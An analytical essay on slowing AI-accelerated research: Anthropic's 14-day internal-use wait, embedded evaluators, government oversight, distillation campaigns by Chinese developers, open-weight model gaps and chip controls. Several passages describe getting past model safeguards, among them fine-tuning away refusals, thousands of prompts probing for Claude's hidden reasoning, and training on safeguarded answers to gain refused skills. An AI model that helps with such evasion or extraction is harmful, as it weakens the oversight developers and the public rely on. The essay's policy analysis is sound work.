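In November Anthropic adopted a limit on its own use of new models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents the limit as a first step towards a law that would slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build their successors. CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic won't use a model that advances the frontier to help develop later models until 14 days after its training ends. Tech Trenches adds that alignment, security and other safety work are exempt.

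During the two-week wait, alignment teams can use a better assistant than capabilities teams can, much as differential access would give defenders early access. The advantage is short, and it doesn't stop capabilities research, because those teams can keep using the previous model.

How much they lose depends on how often new models arrive. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Suppose one arrives every six weeks, or 42 days, and each advances the frontier. Capabilities staff would then be without the newest model for a third of the time:

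14 ÷ 42 ≈ 33%

Amodei recommends that the law require a much longer wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. At one model every six weeks, a 60-day wait would mean that capabilities staff never worked with the newest model. By the time they could use one, its successor would be 18 days old, and with a 90-day wait, two successors would already exist.

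Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how far such waits would delay two milestones. The figures are medians from a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
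| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates are very uncertain. The estimate for the longer wait is also based on the generous assumption that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's proposed law would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a developer could weaken it by giving its own researchers many small updates, none of which counted as a significant advance. Lifland supports waiting periods but wants longer ones.

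Enforcement is a bigger problem for the voluntary version. Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides what counts as safety work and what counts as capabilities work, and that Amodei's essay doesn't commit anyone to check compliance with the 14 days or publish a log of the jobs that used the new model. The distinction is easy to blur. If an alignment team used the new model to write a faster training pipeline in the first week, its colleagues could use the pipeline for capabilities research the next day without breaking the rule, because they had never used the model themselves.

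Anthropic could enforce the simplest part of the rule with ordinary access controls, by keeping the new model off capabilities teams' accounts for 14 days. An outsider could check the permissions and job records without judging anyone's research. The company has restricted internal use before. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

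Amodei doesn't present such measures as sufficient. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, highlights Amodei's statement that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

### What disclosure can show

Publishing information about internal research lets outsiders notice when a company changes what its assistants do, but the company chooses what to publish. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The private version put the central estimate just below a factor of two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. The two statements are consistent, but readers of the public one would have been less worried.

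METR saw the private version and much other data, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe in general terms what was missing.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a roadmap for going faster. This is a reasonable concern, because a full account of how an assistant speeds up capabilities research would help people do it. The redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material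 was dangerous to publish.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are meant to see information that the public can't. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced in October 2026 that a team from METR was getting access similar to an employee's. In an earlier essay, quoted in The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei said such evaluators could check whether a company follows the training and deployment practices it describes.

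According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic is developing three levels of access for evaluators:

| Level | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First, used by SecureBio | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
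| Second | More internal information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Third, used by METR | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level |

At the upper two levels, evaluators can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what it covers. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks and incidents.

These terms would let METR check much of what matters for repurposing, such as whether the people with access to an alignment assistant are allowed it under the company's policy, or why a capabilities team had started using it. But the terms exclude model architecture, customer data and legally privileged information. Improving a model's architecture is a form of capabilities research, so evaluators would have trouble examining some of the projects for which a company might most want to repurpose its assistant.

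Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs doubts that six people can audit a frontier developer. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he says they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and some things would go unreviewed. Six people could probably still check a narrow rule like the 14-day wait, because they would need only the date a model finished training and the records of who used it. Judging the purpose of every research project would take far more staff.

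Evaluators also need someone to act on what they find. Amodei has compared them to bank examiners. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank examiners are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can publish a finding that Anthropic moved an alignment assistant to capabilities research, but it can't order the company to move it back. Anthropic also chooses its own evaluators. It says they shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate, which removes one conflict of interest. An evaluator may still worry about losing access.

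### Proposals for government oversight

Two proposals, from April 2025 and August 2026, would give governments a larger role. *Bare Minimum Mitigations*, the earlier one, grew out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from several countries. It recommends monitoring computing power. It also recommends that developers quickly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risk that emerges from AI-accelerated research, including risks from models they use only internally. When Clymer and colleagues wrote it, the US and UK testing institutes had no way to track such internal models.

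The paper also recommends security strong enough to stop insiders from stealing AI software, and warns that most of the necessary practices take over two years to prepare. However, its monitoring is aimed at unauthorised use, so it would not flag a large capabilities project that a company's leaders had approved. Disclosure would cover such a project only if the company judged the resulting risk potentially catastrophic.

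The later proposal comes from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) makes 23 recommendations, including laws on transparency about automated research, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Whistleblowers could be especially useful against repurposing, because employees who work with an assistant are usually the first to know that its use has changed.

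Fist and colleagues also suggest what a government might do when automated research becomes too risky. It would set thresholds for the dangerous activities. If a company crossed one, the government would offer it incentives to move computing power and staff into new applications of AI or into making automated research safer. In effect, this would encourage the company to turn capabilities assistants into alignment assistants. The government would still have to tell capabilities research from alignment research, and a company with a strong lead might turn down the incentives.

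It is hard for outsiders to check whether insiders are repurposing an AI research assistant. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* says that a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Fist and colleagues recommend developing technology that verifies what AI hardware is doing and building a data centre to demonstrate it. They also recommend at least $84 million a year for CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. These steps would prepare for oversight but wouldn't yet let an inspector detect repurposing.

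Legal power to stop a project would fill the gap that Karpf describes. Anthropic has proposed that governments be able to block dangerous deployments, with fines that are based on a company's worldwide revenue and rise for repeated violations. In his November essay, Amodei goes further and proposes letting the government block training and internal use as well as public releases. That would cover a developer's own use of its assistant, which rules on public releases don't. But Tech Trenches points out that Amodei names no bill or sponsor for the essay's speed limit.

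### Restrictions that a developer can retrain away

Model-level restrictions don't restrain a developer that changes its mind. It has the weights, computing power, training data and people who know how the model was made, so it can fine-tune away trained refusals, restore filtered knowledge or turn on a GRAM module.

A developer may also keep a less restricted version, like the early Claude Fable 5.2 that METR tested. Staff with access to such a version wouldn't have to remove the restrictions.

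A restriction in a model's weights could still hold against individual employees. If an alignment team received only a model that lacked the company's secret training methods, a dishonest member couldn't get those methods from it by prompting. Restoring them would require data and a training job, and the company could require two approvals for each. Such a restriction can usefully add to access controls, provided that the company controls the unrestricted versions more tightly than the restricted one.

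For the company as a whole, the only real obstacle is having to retrain the model. Pretraining it again to restore missing knowledge could take months, which might discourage a company in a hurry, but a short fine-tuning run would discourage almost nobody. Either kind of retraining still leaves records that an embedded evaluator could look for, and a new training run is easier to recognise than a change in what researchers ask an existing assistant to do.

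## Do copying and open-weight rivals undo both?

Someone who can't get a restricted AI research assistant may be able to use another model instead. They could train one to imitate the assistant's answers, or download a rival's open-weight model that is nearly as good. Access controls and restrictions in the assistant's weights don't apply to other models, so how long either barrier remains effective depends on how quickly these substitutes improve.

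### What a copy learns from answers

In distillation, a copier sends questions or tasks to a strong "teacher" model, keeps the useful answers, and fine-tunes a weaker "student" model to produce similar ones. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters report from November 2026, gives an early example. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and built 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method gets repeated use out of one expensive query.

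A copier can also use the teacher model to grade answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a scoring guide and used the grades as the reward for reinforcement learning. A student model trained this way learns from its own attempts instead of only imitating the teacher's wording.

Copiers particularly want the reasoning a model writes before its final answer, because it shows the steps, so Anthropic withholds the raw version. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a company that sent over 12,000 requests, each trying a different way to get Claude to reveal its reasoning. Most failed, and the company built a larger campaign on the ones that worked.

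Distillation doesn't give the student model the teacher's weights, and it can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities. The Shanghai researchers warned that developers who rely on it too heavily will depend on other companies' breakthroughs. Copying also requires repeated access to leading models. During a distillation campaign by the Chinese developer MiniMax, Anthropic released a new model, and MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

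Most of the teacher's safeguards don't transfer to the student. Its filters remain on the developer's servers, and a copier who wants an unrestricted student can leave refusals out of the training data. But a teacher that never learned a secret training method can't reveal it in an answer, so the student will lack it too unless the copier finds it elsewhere.

A model that refuses forbidden requests may still pass on the related skills to a model trained on its answers. Kaunismaa, Hughes and colleagues found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* that training open-weight models on a safeguarded model's harmless answers made them better at related tasks the safeguarded model was meant to refuse. Anthropic likewise found that gains in general reasoning carry over to subjects that the answers collected for training barely mention.

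Neither finding concerns AI research, but the skills should transfer at least as easily there. Suppose a customer asks an alignment assistant to complete 5,000 alignment tasks, such as repairing training scripts and choosing control conditions. Each request looks legitimate. A student model trained on the answers would learn to repair training scripts, and its owner could then ask it to raise another model's mathematics scores.

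### The accusation against six companies

On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of taking billions of tokens from American models. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the agencies call distillation "the critical core" of the companies' model development and say the Chinese government probably knew about it. They also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, an open-weight model.

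China rejected the accusation. Its embassy in Washington called the American complaints an attack on the progress of China's AI industry, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. Sources also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

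The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the companies' work, but neither shows how much the models improved. One of their dates is also doubtful. They list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, although the company couldn't quantify them precisely. Distillation clearly helped, but nobody has shown publicly that it was the main cause of the models' improvement.

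There is better evidence on the volume. In February, Anthropic attributed over 16 million exchanges, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. An exchange is a request and its answer. Its September counts are much larger:

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Nearly 5,000 in one of two main pools |
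| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 5,380 in one operation |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | No figure |
| Z.ai | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 in one operation |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Over 1,500 |

Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and showed those customers Claude's answers. The companies saved only some of these exchanges for training.

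Some of the accounts were also used directly for capabilities research. Alibaba used Claude to help build reinforcement learning environments and to study model architectures. Z.ai used it to score and filter training data. These companies did not need to disguise an alignment assistant's purpose, because they could use ordinary Opus models, which also answer requests that Fable's classifiers block.

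### Identity checks, rate limits and logs

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers known as transfer stations. These resellers open accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, or use API keys stolen from real customers. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with unrelated traffic.

Logs are better suited to catching copying than to catching someone who quietly repurposes an assistant. A single request for careful data analysis looks harmless, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of coordinated accounts look suspicious. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists other signs, including use around the clock and new subscriptions that quickly reach their maximum. An alignment team running automated tests overnight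 could produce some of the same patterns, so a reviewer would need more than one sign.

Rate limits raise the cost of copying on a large scale. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts:

3,000,000 ÷ 3,500 ≈ 857 exchanges per account per day

A limit of 100 answers a day per account would have required about 30,000 accounts for the same traffic. But it would also interrupt a legitimate research agent in the middle of a long task. It would do little against a small campaign, because ten accounts could collect 5,000 answers, the number the Shanghai researchers used, in five days.

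Identity checks make replacement accounts harder to open. Anthropic has tightened them for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, the account types copiers had exploited most often. But when it banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, the traffic quickly moved to the second. A stolen API key may belong to a company that passed every check, and a copier who buys saved conversations from a reseller doesn't need an account. Sharing information between developers and cloud companies helps with campaigns spread over several services, which no single company can see in full.

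The US agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers. A developer could shorten the reasoning, vary the style or switch the account to a weaker model. This would make the copied data less useful, but honest users mistaken for copiers would get weakened answers without knowing it, as under Fable 5's silent safeguard. It would be safer to limit these measures to confirmed copiers.

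Strong safeguards on one model can lead people to use another. Anthropic reports that Z.ai tried to copy Fable's hacking skills but gave up because the cybersecurity safeguards degraded its attempts. Z.ai's staff switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The companies accused of copying also make most of the best open-weight models. In September the strongest open-weight models included Moonshot's Kimi K3, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, according to Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026). Whatever these companies learn from American models can therefore reach anyone who downloads theirs.

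Several groups have estimated how many months open-weight models trail closed ones. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports figures from Mozilla and the research group Epoch AI. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the gap in hacking skill. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* describes work by the engineer Sebastian Raschka, who compares each major open-weight model's release date with the date a closed model first scored as high.

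| Estimate | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla, from METR's data on task length | September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | Reported September 2026 | About 4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | July 2026 | About 4 months |
| AISI, long simulated attacks | July 2026 | About 7 months |
| Raschka, general index at release | December 2026 | About 2 to 6 months |

None of these isolates AI research. METR's data comes closest, because it covers software work and measures tasks by how long they take a human. Mozilla estimates that closed models complete half of the tasks that take experts 8 to 12 hours, and that this length doubles every 5.5 months. A lag of 4.4 months then means that open-weight models can handle tasks a little over half as long:

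(1/2)^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 0.57

The gap may be wider for a research agent that has to work for days. AISI found a larger gap on its long attacks, which involve many dependent steps. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* notes that AISI considers this weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. However, some testers run open-weight models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions private, and *How far behind are open models?* points out that faults in that hosting can make the models look worse than they are.

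The gap between open-weight and closed models has narrowed since 2024, but not steadily. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 Epoch AI estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, put the gap at 4 to 8 months. On WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems, open-weight models still hadn't caught up with OpenAI's o1 after 11 months, according to the 2025 analysis *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*.

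Mozilla also calculates that open-weight models are improving faster than closed ones, with task length doubling every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, the gap would close in about 11 months. That forecast deserves caution because Mozilla promotes open models. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* also reports that a similar gap in Mozilla's benchmark data fell almost to zero in February 2025 before widening again. Developers who depend on copying would also find it harder to overtake the models they copy.

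Someone who has a copy of a model may not be able to run it. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's suggested setup uses at least 64 processors. The best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points lower on Mozilla's index than the best overall, and the best that fits on a single processor scored 23 points lower. A small group can avoid this problem by paying a hosting company to run the model. The company could keep logs or apply filters, but it may have little reason to look for capabilities research.

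### What a few months are worth

A barrier protects only the assistant's advantage over the best freely available alternative, and only until that alternative catches up. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. If open-weight models stay about four months behind, one of them will match it around early March 2027. After that, restricting Fable 5.2 would do little to keep anyone from that level of research help.

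A developer that also restricts each successor can keep a lead of about four months. This slows companies competing at the frontier much more than people for whom an older model is good enough.

OpenAI's estimates for its own agents give a rough idea of the size of such a lead. The rise from 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March to 46% in October averages about 3.3 percentage points a month. If progress was steady, the agents would have completed about 33% four months before October:

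46 − (4 × 3.3) ≈ 33

By this measure, the restricted assistant would finish nearly half of such tasks and the free alternative about a third. The comparison assumes that open-weight models follow the same path as OpenAI's internal agents, which may be more capable than anything the public can use.

The value of the delay depends on how people use it. Security teams could fix software before attackers get the same tools, and alignment researchers could test methods on the strongest models before others can run them without oversight. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends extending the American lead through chip controls and action against distillation, to give the government more time and leverage to manage automated AI research. The delay helps less if the leading developer uses it to accelerate its own capabilities research, because safeguards then have to catch up with a stronger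 model.

Open-weight developers could lengthen the delay by holding back their most capable models. Özcan and colleagues propose that developers release weights only after showing they can manage the risks. The companies closest to the frontier may not agree. Z.ai co-founder Jie Tang has said developers should make the most advanced capabilities as widely available as possible.

### Computing power as a separate barrier

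An unrestricted assistant can propose experiments and write the code for them, but running them still requires chips. Governments and cloud companies can therefore limit capabilities research by controlling access to chips. Unlike a filter or a trained refusal, this barrier works the same way whether the assistant is stolen, distilled or downloaded.

Suppose a research project spends 80% of its time waiting for experiments and 20% on planning and coding. An assistant that makes planning and coding ten times faster reduces the total only slightly:

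0.80 + (0.20 ÷ 10) = 0.82 of the original time

The project goes about 1.2 times as fast. If the team also had enough extra processors to halve the waiting, the total time would fall to 0.42 of the original, and the project would go about 2.4 times as fast. A team that is short of chips can therefore lose much of a good assistant's value.

The United States has limited sales of advanced chips to China for years, but Chinese companies can also use chips in other countries. Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-East Asian data centres in 2025, according to Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule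 Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026).

Chip limits may also restrict distillation. Anthropic, which supports export controls, argues that large-scale copying requires advanced chips because the copier still has to train the student model. But NDTV's report describes distillation as a way for Chinese developers to offset the chip restrictions, because a stronger model has already done some of the expensive work for them.

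The new rule is poorly suited to preventing repurposing in general. It depends on who uses the computing power, so it would hinder Chinese alignment and capabilities projects equally and wouldn't affect an American company at all. Such limits also wouldn't stop experiments as small as those in *PostTrainBench*. Chinese developers can avoid the rule by using Chinese chips. Z.ai trained its 744-billion-weight GLM-5 entirely on Huawei processors, according to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*.

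Better algorithms weaken the barrier further, since the computing power needed to train a model to a given level has historically halved about every eight months. The price of running a model as good as GPT-4 has fallen faster, from about $20 to $0.40 per million tokens in three years, according to Business Standard. That is a halving every 6.4 months, though competition between sellers and cheaper hardware account for part of the drop.

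DeepSeek has an eighth of the effective compute that OpenAI planned for its research intern. If DeepSeek got no more chips but its methods improved at the historical rate, halving the compute needed every eight months, it would close that gap in 24 months. OpenAI would have advanced by then, so DeepSeek would still be behind. But it could do the research that OpenAI had planned, which matters if the danger comes from reaching a certain level of capability and not from being first.

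Finding more efficient training methods is capabilities research, so a repurposed assistant could help remove the shortage of computing power that limits it. The shortage slows this search, because the assistant has to test its ideas and some methods that work on small models fail on large ones. But it can first rule out many bad ideas on small models, which takes little computing power, and once anyone publishes a method that works, every developer short of chips can use it.
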